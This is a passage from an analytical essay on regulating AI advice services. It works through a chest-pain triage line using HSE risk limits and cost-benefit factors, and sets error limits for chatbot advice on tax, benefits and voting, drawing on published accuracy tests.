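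The logs can also show other signs of failure. If the share of callers told to wait jumps from 65% to 72% overnight, the cause is probably not a change in the callers, and the model or its instructions may have changed. If nurses suddenly correct far less of the advice, the operator can test whether they are still checking it by adding a few known errors to the advice they review before it reaches callers.

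### Testing again after every update

Frequent updates limit how much evidence an operator can collect about any one version of a model. The service in the example handles 500 emergencies a month. If its operator replaces the model every month, no version will handle more than 500, and even a version that makes no errors will have an upper bound of 0.6% on its error rate. Collecting the 6,000 emergencies needed to show an error rate below 0.05% would mean keeping the same model for a year.

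Freezing the model for a year would also deny patients any improvements. Regulators are trying out predetermined change control plans, in which the manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it will make and how it will control them and assess their effects. It can then make those changes without asking permission each time. According to the NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, the programme applied this idea to a tool based on a large language model. The commissioners agreed in March that such plans needed to include monitoring after release.

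For an advice service, the plan could allow the operator to correct a clinic's opening hours after a quick check. A new model would have to pass the full set of secret test cases and then serve perhaps 5% of callers at first, while the old version served the rest. The operator could compare the two versions on similar callers in the same weeks and return everyone to the old one if the new one did worse. Extending the service to babies would fall outside the plan and need new authorisation.

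This works only if the operator knows when the model has changed. Many services run on another company's model, and the supplier may update it without telling anyone. The operator's contract should therefore require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The operator can also run the same few hundred test cases through the service every night and investigate any sudden shift in the answers. The commission recommended that the MHRA be able to identify the version of each deployed device, which would help investigators connect a group of deaths to a particular update.

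### Who can withdraw the service

Several people should be able to stop a service, and none of them should need the others' agreement.

| Who | When they would act | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's clinician on duty | A dangerous error or a stopping score | The whole service, or one kind of advice |
| A hospital or surgery that uses it | A local problem | Its use there |
| The company that supplies the model | A fault in the model | That version, for every customer |
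| The regulator | An operator who fails to act, or a fault across several services | Its sale and use |

Reaching the stopping score should suspend the service automatically, so that restarting it requires a decision. The clinician who can stop the service should not receive a bonus based on the number of calls it handles. The regulator's role matters most when the operator has a commercial reason to delay, so the commission asked for stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

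The commission also wanted contracts to divide responsibilities between manufacturers and healthcare providers, so that frontline staff were not "left carrying the full weight" after deployment. A receptionist who notices the AI giving odd advice needs to be able to phone someone with the authority to act on it.

Withdrawing an AI advice line can itself cause harm. If the line handles 10,000 calls a month and nurses can take only 3,000, stopping it leaves 7,000 callers to wait or give up. The operator should keep a tested fallback, such as the previous version of the model or a recorded message telling people with certain symptoms to call an ambulance. The operator can often withdraw only part of the service. If the fault is in advice about children, for example, nurses can take calls about children while the AI continues to handle calls about adults.

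Before restarting the service, the operator should have to show what went wrong, test the correction on new cases of the same kind, and contact people who may have received the faulty advice. In the first days after a fault, some of these people may still be at home with an emergency that a nurse could recognise over the telephone. The service should then restart at an earlier stage, with fewer callers and closer supervision, because its previous clean record did not reveal the fault.

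## A worked case: AI advice for callers with chest pain

Suppose nurses answer a telephone line for people with chest pain, and the operator wants an AI service to take over the calls. The nurse figures below come from the Swedish survey by Arvidsson and colleagues, and everything else about the line is invented.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a year, one per person | 100,000 | Assumed |
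| Share of callers with an emergency | 5% | Assumed |
| Nurses' sensitivity and specificity | 84% and 34% | Swedish survey |
| AI's sensitivity and specificity | 95% and 50% | Assumed, equal to the physicians' minimum in the survey |
| Missed callers who die but would have lived with prompt care | 2% | Assumed |

On these figures, 5,000 callers have an emergency and 95,000 do not. The nurses miss 16% of the emergencies and needlessly refer 66% of the other callers. The AI misses 5% and needlessly refers 50%.

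| | Nurses | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 800 | 250 |
| Needless referrals | 62,700 | 47,500 |
| Callers told to stay at home | 33,100 | 47,750 |
| Preventable deaths | 16 | 5 |
| Risk of death per caller | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 20,000 |

The AI does better than the nurses on both kinds of error, so nobody has to decide how many needless referrals to accept to avoid one missed emergency. Its advice to stay at home is also more reliable. About 1 in 191 callers who get that advice from the AI has an emergency, compared with 1 in 41 for the nurses.

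### Checking the inputs against real callers

*Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* (Manten, De Clercq and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,433 people who rang an out-of-hours primary care centre in the Netherlands with chest pain. The Dutch triage protocol had a sensitivity of 83.0% for emergencies and a specificity of 42.3%. A systematic review, *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, gives a similar sensitivity of 82.6% for acute coronary syndrome among people who called with chest pain. The assumed sensitivity of 84% is therefore realistic, but the specificity assumed for the nurses may be too low. With the Dutch specificity, the AI would avoid about 7,300 needless referrals a year instead of 15,200.

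The 5% is harder to judge. In the Dutch study, 6.8% of callers had acute coronary syndrome, but 16.4% had an emergency of some kind, including urgent conditions of the lungs and abdomen.

A later study at the same centre, *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026), gives a very different baseline. It found that the protocol had a sensitivity of 97.2% (35 of 36 emergencies) but a specificity of only 19.7%. Nurses with that sensitivity would miss about 140 emergencies a year on the invented line, so an AI that missed 250 would be worse. But the study covered only 280 of 1,254 eligible callers, and staff had rated 81% of those 280 as highly urgent, compared with 62% of the rest. The 97.2% is therefore probably too high for callers in general.

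The 83.0% may also be too high. Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* that some heart attacks among callers who never reached a hospital may have gone unrecorded. The operator should measure its own nurses' performance before relying on any of these figures.

### When the existing service is over the limit

The nurse line's risk of 1 in 6,250 is above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. If the limit were applied literally, an ordinary nurse line would fall in the unacceptable region, and its operator would have to improve or close it.

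But HSE meant that limit for imposed risks. The nurses did not cause anyone's heart attack, and the 16 who died were people they failed to rescue. Closing the line would also lead to more deaths. If callers judged their own symptoms and recognised 67.5% of emergencies, as laypeople did in the test of written cases described earlier, they would miss 1,625 emergencies and about 33 would die, or 1 in 3,100 callers.

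This defence has a gap, because replacing the nurses does impose a risk on callers whose emergency a nurse would have recognised but the AI misses. There can be at most 250 of these callers, because the AI misses 250 emergencies in total, so the imposed risk is at most 5 deaths a year, or 1 in 20,000. If the AI's errors were independent of the nurses', there would be 210 such callers, and the AI would recognise 760 emergencies that the nurses would have missed.

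A sensible regulator would apply the 1 in 10,000 limit to this added risk and compare the rest of the service with what callers would otherwise have. The AI passes both tests. The nurse line's breach is still a warning that the existing service needs improving, and switching to the AI would be one way to improve it.

### A clinician's call to everyone told to stay at home

The operator must next reduce the remaining risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a clinician could phone all 47,750 callers whom the AI tells to stay at home. At an assumed £10 a call, this would cost about £0.48 million a year. If the clinicians catch 60% of the 250 missed emergencies, they find 150 and prevent 3 deaths, at a cost of about £160,000 per death prevented.

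HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* estimates that a fatal injury at work costs society £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, somewhat more than the round £2 million used earlier as the value of preventing a fatality. This includes £1,694,000 in human costs and £570,000 in financial costs, such as lost output. With the HSE figure, the disproportion factor for the phone calls is 0.07 (£160,000 ÷ £2,264,000). UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, advises its members that they must adopt any measure with a factor below 1.

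The clinicians would also send some healthy people to hospital. If they sent 5% of the healthy callers, at £200 each, the total cost would double, but the factor would still be only 0.14, so the calls are clearly reasonably practicable.

The same duty applies to the nurse line. Switching to the AI would prevent 11 deaths a year even without the clinicians' calls. Under HSE's lowest factor of 2, an operator who wanted to keep the nurses would have to show that the AI cost at least £50 million a year more. HSE also subtracts a measure's savings from its cost, so the 15,200 fewer needless referrals would make keeping the nurses even harder to justify.

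### An examination for everyone else

After the phone calls, 47,600 callers remain at home, and 100 of them have an emergency that both the AI and the clinician missed. Suppose the operator could have a doctor examine all 47,600 in person at £200 each, and that the doctors would catch 80% of the missed emergencies. This would cost £9.5 million and prevent 1.6 deaths, which is £5.95 million per death prevented and gives a disproportion factor of 2.6.

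Whether the operator has to pay depends on which factor counts as gross.

| Limit on the factor | Where it comes from | Most the operator must pay per death prevented | Examine everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | HSE's nuclear inspectors, low risk to the public | £4.5 million | No |
| 3 | HSE's nuclear inspectors, upper figure for workers | £6.8 million | Yes |
| 10 | HSE's nuclear inspectors, high risk to the public; UKOPA | £22.6 million | Yes |

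UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 unless a member company has already set its own. In one of its hypothetical examples, extra patrols along a suburban pipeline have a factor of 4.1, and UKOPA does not consider their cost grossly disproportionate. According to UKOPA, the Irish energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and a robust justification for anything below 10. A pipeline company with the chest pain line's figures would therefore probably have to pay for the examinations.

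The remaining risk is 2 deaths per 100,000 callers, or 1 in 50,000, which is well below the upper limit but not trivial. If the required factor rose in a straight line from 2 at a risk of one in a million to 10 at 1 in 10,000, it would be about 3.5 here, and the operator would have to pay. The straight line is only an assumption, but it shows that an operator cannot choose 2 just because it is the most convenient figure.

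The factor also depends on the value of preventing a fatality. Using only the human cost, which may suit retired callers better, raises the factor to 3.5. Using UKOPA's £2.5 million lowers it to 2.4. Neither change affects the conclusion at 2 or at 10.

Leaving out non-fatal harm matters more. The examinations would find 80 emergencies, and about 78 of those patients would have survived anyway, some with permanent heart damage. If earlier treatment were worth an average of more than about £14,500 to each of them, the factor would fall below 2 and the operator would have to pay even under the most lenient rule. For comparison, HSE values a case of work-related illness that causes a week or more of absence at £51,100.

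The operator's best argument against the examinations is that they could delay care for other patients. With the examinations in place, all 100,000 callers would see a clinician in person, either in hospital or afterwards, so the line would no longer spare anyone a visit. If the 47,600 appointments came from existing surgeries, other people would wait longer, and some of them would be ill too. The operator can count that transferred risk against the measure, but has to estimate it.

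Examining only the callers at highest risk would avoid much of this problem. UKOPA similarly suggests protecting the stretches of pipeline that contribute most to the risk. In the 2022 study by Manten and colleagues, the 22.5% of callers with a history of cardiovascular disease had 41.7% of the emergencies. The comparison below of the two groups assumes that the emergencies still missed after the phone calls follow the same pattern.

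| Callers examined | Cost | Deaths prevented | Disproportion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a history of cardiovascular disease | £2.1 million | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Everyone else | £7.4 million | 0.93 | 3.5 |

The operator would have to examine the first group under any of the factors in use. Whether it would have to examine the second group still depends on the factor and on the value of preventing non-fatal harm.

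Combining the measures in one calculation would hide this choice. The phone calls and examinations together cost £10.0 million and prevent 4.6 deaths, a factor of about 1, so the whole package looks like an easy decision. But the phone calls prevent 3 of those 4.6 deaths for less than 5% of the money.

### Which conclusions survive different assumptions

The 2% chance that a missed caller dies but would have lived with prompt care is an assumption not based on any study, and the Dutch figures show how much the share of emergencies can vary. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

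| Change | Risk per caller, nurses | Risk per caller, AI alone | Factor for phone calls | Factor for examining everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 6,250 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.07 | 2.6 |
| 0.5% of missed callers die | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 80,000 | 0.28 | 10.5 |
| 5% of missed callers die | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 8,000 | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| 2% of callers have an emergency | 1 in 15,600 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.18 | 6.8 |
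| 16.4% of callers have an emergency | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 6,100 | 0.02 | 0.7 |

The AI's advantage over the nurses remains under every change because it depends only on the sensitivity and specificity of the AI and the nurses. The case for the phone calls also holds under every change. Even if only 2% of callers had an emergency and only 0.5% of callers with missed emergencies died, the factor would be 0.7.

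The conclusion that the nurse line exceeds the limit no longer holds. If 5% of callers have an emergency, the line exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if more than 1.25% of the callers whose emergencies it misses die. The AI alone exceeds the limit in two rows of the table, but the phone calls bring the risk back within the limit in both.

The verdict on examining everyone is the least stable, with factors from 0.7 to 10.5. It also depends on how well the phone calls work. If the clinicians tended to agree with the AI and caught fewer than about 47% of its misses, instead of 60%, enough emergencies would remain to bring the factor for the examinations below 2, which would strengthen the case for them.

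The two assumptions are also linked, because counting more conditions as emergencies raises their share of calls but probably lowers the average chance of death from a missed one. An operator who took 16.4% from one study and 5% from another, without checking that both used the same definition of an emergency, could greatly overestimate the deaths.

The assumed success rate of the checks may be too high. It implies that only 0.2% of callers at home would have an undetected emergency after the phone calls. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, which covers 64,404 patients in Western Australia, found that 0.4% of those sent home from hospital had a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome within 30 days. Those patients may have been at higher risk than the callers, and some may have fallen ill after discharge. Even so, two phone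 calls are unlikely to detect emergencies more reliably than a hospital visit.

### How many emergencies the test needs

The AI's 95% sensitivity is an assumption until a test supports it. At a minimum, the test should rule out a sensitivity below the nurses' 84%. Recognising 18 out of 18 emergencies would do that, because an AI with 84% sensitivity would manage it less than 5% of the time (0.84^18 ≈ 0.04). But an AI that really recognises 95% of emergencies would fail this test more often than not, by missing at least one of the 18.

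| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed to rule out 84% | Chance that an AI with 95% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 40% |
| 2 | 38 | 70% |
| 5 | 63 | 91% |

The protocol's 84% sensitivity is also uncertain. Its confidence interval in the 2022 study ran from 77.6% to 87.6%. Showing that the AI's sensitivity is above 87.6% would take about 135 emergencies with no more than 10 misses. If emergencies make up 5% of calls, that means following up about 2,700 callers.

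The 2026 study by Manten and colleagues shows that these numbers can be hard to reach. The researchers expected up to 165 emergencies in six months and needed at least 70, but got 36 because staff asked so few callers the study's questions. The protocol recognised 35 of them, which was enough to rule out a recognition rate of 84%. It recognised all 13 cases of acute coronary syndrome, but the confidence interval for that group still went down to 75.3%.

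The test should also use new callers. In the 2022 study, the researchers applied INTERCHEST, a simple points score for chest pain, to old records. With a cutoff of 2 points, it identified 81.7% of emergencies, almost as many as the protocol, with 234 fewer referrals. In the 2026 study, the same cutoff identified only 66.7% of emergencies. That estimate is rough because it is based on 36 emergencies, but an operator who had relied on the old records could have introduced a much more dangerous service.

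The test also needs a limit on needless referrals. According to *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage*, ambulance services' decisions on callers with suspected COVID-19 had 95% sensitivity but only 17.2% specificity. An AI with those figures would pass the test above but needlessly refer about 78,700 callers with chest pain, 16,000 more than the nurses. Specificity is easy to measure because 2,700 callers would include more than 2,500 without an emergency.

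Results for women and men need to be reported separately. In the 2025 study by Manten and colleagues, 71.7% of women with acute coronary syndrome and 64.2% of men with the condition received the highest urgency code. These groups included only 46 women and 53 men, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The deployment rule

For the invented line, the regulator's conditions could read as follows.

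1. Nurses continue to make the decisions while the AI assesses the same new callers in the background. The operator follows up every caller for six weeks.
2. The test includes 68 emergencies in women and 68 in men. The AI may miss no more than 5 in either group, and must needlessly refer fewer callers than the nurses do.
3. Once the AI takes over, a clinician phones everyone it tells to stay at home.
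4. A doctor examines those with a history of cardiovascular disease. The operator examines everyone else too, unless it can show that the cost, including harm to other patients, is grossly disproportionate.
5. The nurses take the calls back if follow-up shows that the AI recognises fewer emergencies than they did.

An AI that really recognises 95% of emergencies in both groups has about a 77% chance of meeting the sensitivity requirement. The regulator could raise that chance by requiring a larger test and allowing proportionately more misses.

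The fifth condition has to count missed emergencies because the extra deaths would not stand out, as with the faulty update described earlier. About 1.5% of the Dutch callers with known outcomes died within six weeks, from any cause. At that rate, 1,500 of the line's callers would die each year, give or take about 40 by chance. The AI prevents only 11 deaths, which is smaller than that variation.

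## Setting limits for advice on money, law and public services

HSE states its main limits as annual risks of death, so they can't be applied directly to advice on tax, benefits or voting. A regulator first has to decide what counts as serious harm when a wrong answer makes someone lose money, a legal right or a vote.

In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) reports a serious error. It asked the UK government's chatbot whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot answered that no tax would be due. But tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. If the house was a second home that had gained £100,000 in value, a higher-rate taxpayer could owe about £23,000, with no sale proceeds to pay it from.

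*How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026) discusses a much less harmful error. A Google AI summary gave £13 as the online fee for setting up a charity, when forming a company online costs £100. The user would probably discover this before paying and lose only a little time. Each of these answers would count as one error in an accuracy figure.

### Severity when nobody dies

The severity of a financial or legal error depends on the size of the loss relative to the user's income, whether the user can reverse it, how soon they find out and how vulnerable they are. The thresholds in the table are assumed.

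| Class | What the user loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | More than three months' income, a home, a legal right or a vote, with no practical way to get it back | Giving away a second home in the belief that no tax is due |
| Moderate | Between a week's and three months' income, or more if the user can recover it | Not claiming a benefit for two months |
| Mild | Less than a week's income | A small penalty for a late form |
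| Negligible | A little time | A wrong fee that the user discovers before paying |

A user with no savings who loses £300 may be unable to pay the rent, so graders should rate an error one class higher if the service is mainly for people in debt or on very low incomes.

How long an error takes to discover can also change its class. People in Great Britain usually have one month to appeal to a tribunal against a benefits decision, and the tribunal can accept a late appeal for up to another 12 months. Someone who was wrongly told not to appeal can probably still do so if they discover the mistake after six weeks, but not after two years. Tax errors can also stay hidden for a long time. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* that incorrect answers from the US tax authority's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns, and they may learn of the mistake only when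 the authority checks.

### The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot that LITRG tested, answers questions using the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built it and first tested it with users in November 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer, the minister Vallance (2024) put its accuracy at 80%. According to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the first trial fell short of the accuracy demanded for a site like GOV.UK.

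Two later pilots drew 26,000 questions from more than 10,000 users. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen to 90%, from 76% in its earliest benchmark. Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the inaccurate answers covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers to those answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 got none.

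The Government Digital Service (GDS) widened access to GOV.UK Chat in stages. It capped one trial at 2,000 users, according to GDS's official record of the tool, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) describes a quiet release to GOV.UK app users in March 2026, followed by the official launch in May.

Neither the official record nor the account of the pilots specifies how accurate the chatbot had to be before wider release. GDS said instead that the chatbot's scores were in line with industry benchmarks, and higher than those of consumer AI assistants on questions about government. This comparison shows that the technology is up to date, but not that a 10% error rate is tolerable. According to the official record, the chatbot has no comparable predecessor. But the government's helplines, which receive more than 100,000 calls a day, are an obvious human baseline because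 the chatbot is meant to reduce demand on them.

The most dangerous answers may be those that are right for most people. LITRG told the chatbot about a pension of £33,000 and asked whether the winter fuel payment had to be repaid. The chatbot answered "No", which is right only if the person's taxable income from all sources is £35,000 or less. It then suggested checking this, but some users will read only the first line. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* considers this kind of omission a harder problem than an obvious invention. LITRG's small test suggested that accuracy on tax was below 90%.

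The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) recommends giving a partial answer, or no answer, rather than a misleading one. That is sensible for the winter fuel question. But someone whose appeal is due tomorrow could lose as much from no answer as from a wrong one, unless the chatbot passes them to a person who can help.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) contains 22,066 questions and answers based on GOV.UK text, which is enough to measure quite low error rates. But because it is built from published guidance, it may not show whether a chatbot asks about income the user forgot to mention.

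### Tests on money, law and voting

In September 2025, the consumer group Which? put 40 questions on subjects including money, law and consumer rights to six AI tools. Ashfords' *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?* (2025) gives overall scores from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. Which? also marked qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so these scores are not accuracy rates. In a separate test of 15 personal finance questions, Which? gave up to 20 marks for each of five criteria, so an answer with no marks for accuracy could still score 80 out of 100.

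One question in the larger test mentioned a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. The real allowance was £20,000, and ChatGPT and Copilot failed to notice the mistake, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reported a newer and much worse figure, from research by Saturn, a financial technology firm. Saturn sells software to financial advisers, who compete with free chatbots, so a regulator should examine its questions and grading before relying on the figure.

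In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested AI research tools that legal publishers sell to lawyers. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current tools. Lawyers can also check the cases a tool cites, which a tenant facing eviction usually can't do. The Ministry of Justice told the UK Parliament in July 2026 that a suitably qualified person reviews the output of the AI tools the ministry uses.

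*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest of these tests, which examined what seven AI platforms said about the US midterm elections. Researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good took common questions from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The 5.9% figure is the better basis for a limit on lost votes.

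Gardner reported that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now used voting information compiled with state and local election officials.

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. That figure includes incomplete answers, so it doesn't show that chatbots had improved by October.

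ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) notes that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly use chatbots for information about elections, so few people may be affected so far. But if 100,000 voters in one state asked a chatbot how to cast a ballot, 5.9% got a misleading answer and half of those acted on it, about 2,950 people could lose their vote. Some close races are decided by fewer votes than that.

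### How often human advisers get it wrong

For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors called the national tax authority's helplines 167 times with general questions and assessed 153 recordings of real calls.

| Subject | Test calls answered accurately | Recorded general questions answered accurately | Recorded questions about the caller's own account answered accurately |
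|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tax | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business tax | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87%. About 80% of real calls concern the caller's own account, which a public chatbot can't see. The fairest baseline for a chatbot is therefore accuracy on general questions. For individual tax, that was only 17% or 50%, depending on the sample. The test calls used at most five questions, so a few difficult ones may have lowered the result.

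The auditors also put six questions to AI. The agency's own chatbot, Charlie, answered two accurately, and publicly available AI tools answered five. Five out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 36% to almost 100%, which is too wide a range to establish that these tools are better than the helpline. A regulator also shouldn't accept 17% as the standard to match. Under the French transport rule described earlier, a system with known failings can't serve as the reference.

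Financial advisers have done better in tests. In 2013, the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, published the results of 231 mystery shopping visits to banks and building societies. Advisers gave unsuitable advice in 11% of visits, and in another 15% they did not gather enough information to be sure their advice was suitable. In 2017, its successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed the files on 1,142 pieces of advice from a wider range of firms and judged about 4% unsuitable. The two samples differ, and because advisers write their own files, a file review may also miss questions they should have asked.

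### Standards that judge one case at a time

A British financial adviser must recommend something that suits the client's finances, aims and knowledge. If the advice was unsuitable, the client can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. Solicitors and accountants must use reasonable care and skill, and a client can sue if carelessness caused a loss.

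People misled by officials usually have weaker rights. UK departments can compensate them for maladministration, but these payments are largely discretionary. In Canada, people who file incorrect returns after bad advice from the tax helpline have no legal recourse, according to a tax lawyer quoted by the radio station CJME.

A chatbot's operator can also be liable. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

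All these standards concern whether one person received bad advice and how it harmed them, while a tolerability limit applies to how often bad advice is given. An operator whose chatbot is wrong once in 10,000 answers may still owe compensation for that one answer, and an operator whose chatbot is wrong in 10% of answers may pay nothing if nobody complains.

### When compensation can replace a limit

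If operators had to compensate every user in full, a regulator might not need to limit errors that cost only money. Users would get their money back, and operators would have a financial reason to prevent errors. In practice, the operator pays only part of the loss:

share paid by the operator = chance the user finds out × chance they claim × chance they win

If each chance is one half, the operator pays an eighth of the losses. A safeguard that costs £20,000 and prevents £100,000 of losses would save the operator only £12,500 in compensation, so the operator has no financial reason to add it.

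For many services, the share will be smaller still. *GOV.UK Chat terms and conditions* (2025) makes users responsible for checking the answers. GDS says the chatbot does not attempt to give advice, and the chatbot's official record lists no appeal route because the tool makes no decisions. LITRG tells users to keep screenshots, which would at least help them prove what the chatbot told them.

Compensation works best for small or moderate losses that users notice quickly and can prove. It can't restore a lost vote after an election, so voting advice needs an error limit however generous the compensation is.

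### A worked example: a benefits-advice tool

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a government tool one question about benefits. All the figures in the table are assumed. "Recovered" includes backdated benefits, late appeals and compensation.

| Error that users act on | Users affected | Loss per user | Total loss | Share recovered | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the wrong form | 40 | £50 | £2,000 | 90% | £200 |
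| Does not claim a benefit they are entitled to | 10 | £3,000 | £30,000 | 30% | £21,000 |
| Misses the deadline to appeal against a demand to repay benefits | 2 | £6,000 | £12,000 | 25% | £9,000 |
| Total | 52 | | £44,000 | 31% | £30,200 |

The expected loss is £44 per user, or about £30 after recovery. If the operator eliminated all the form errors, the total number of errors would fall by 77%, but the loss after recovery would fall by less than 1%.

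Unclaimed benefits account for most of the money lost, but people who find out that they are entitled can still claim and stop the loss from growing. The operator can therefore reduce this harm by contacting users again a few weeks later. Missed appeal deadlines need their own strict limit because, once the deadline and any extension have passed, a user generally has to repay the £6,000 even if the demand was wrong.

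That limit also needs to be a percentage of the users who have a deadline. If 20 of the 1,000 users have an appeal deadline approaching, the two who miss it are 0.2% of all users but 10% of those with a deadline.

A regulator could base the limit on the railway standard described earlier, which allows ten times as many serious injuries as deaths. If it treated an irreversible severe loss like a serious injury, HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would become 1 in 1,000. For users who ask one question a year, that allows 1 missed deadline per 1,000 users, or 5% of those with a deadline, which is half the tool's rate.

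The operator would also have to reduce the risk further where practicable. For example, it could add a fixed rule that makes the system ask every user for the date of any decision letter and display the deadline. Suppose the rule costs £20,000 a year for 100,000 users and prevents 80% of missed deadlines. It would save users £720,000, so the operator would clearly have to add it.

The calculation has to count losses to users, not to society as a whole. When wrong advice leads someone not to claim a benefit, the government keeps the money, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis could treat the error as a transfer and find almost no loss. A government that runs an AI advice tool also saves money when the tool wrongly discourages claims, which is a good reason to have someone independent measure its errors.

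### Ruin hidden in an average

Adding up money losses hides what happens to the people who lose most. If a tool cost each of 1,000 users £44, the total would be the same as in the example, but nobody would lose their home.

Part of the reply is to give more weight to losses by poorer people. The Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising policies, has used the formula

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^1.3

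With weights, a loss of £6,000 to someone on half the median income counts as about £14,800. But enough small gains to other users could still outweigh one person's ruin. The regulator therefore needs a separate limit on how many people suffer a severe loss, one that applies however much other users gain. HSE's upper limit on individual risk has the same purpose.

This reply depends on knowing which losses are severe, and a chatbot usually doesn't know whether a user has savings. The operator could follow up with a random sample of users and try harder to reach those who have moved or changed their phone number, since some of them may have lost their homes.
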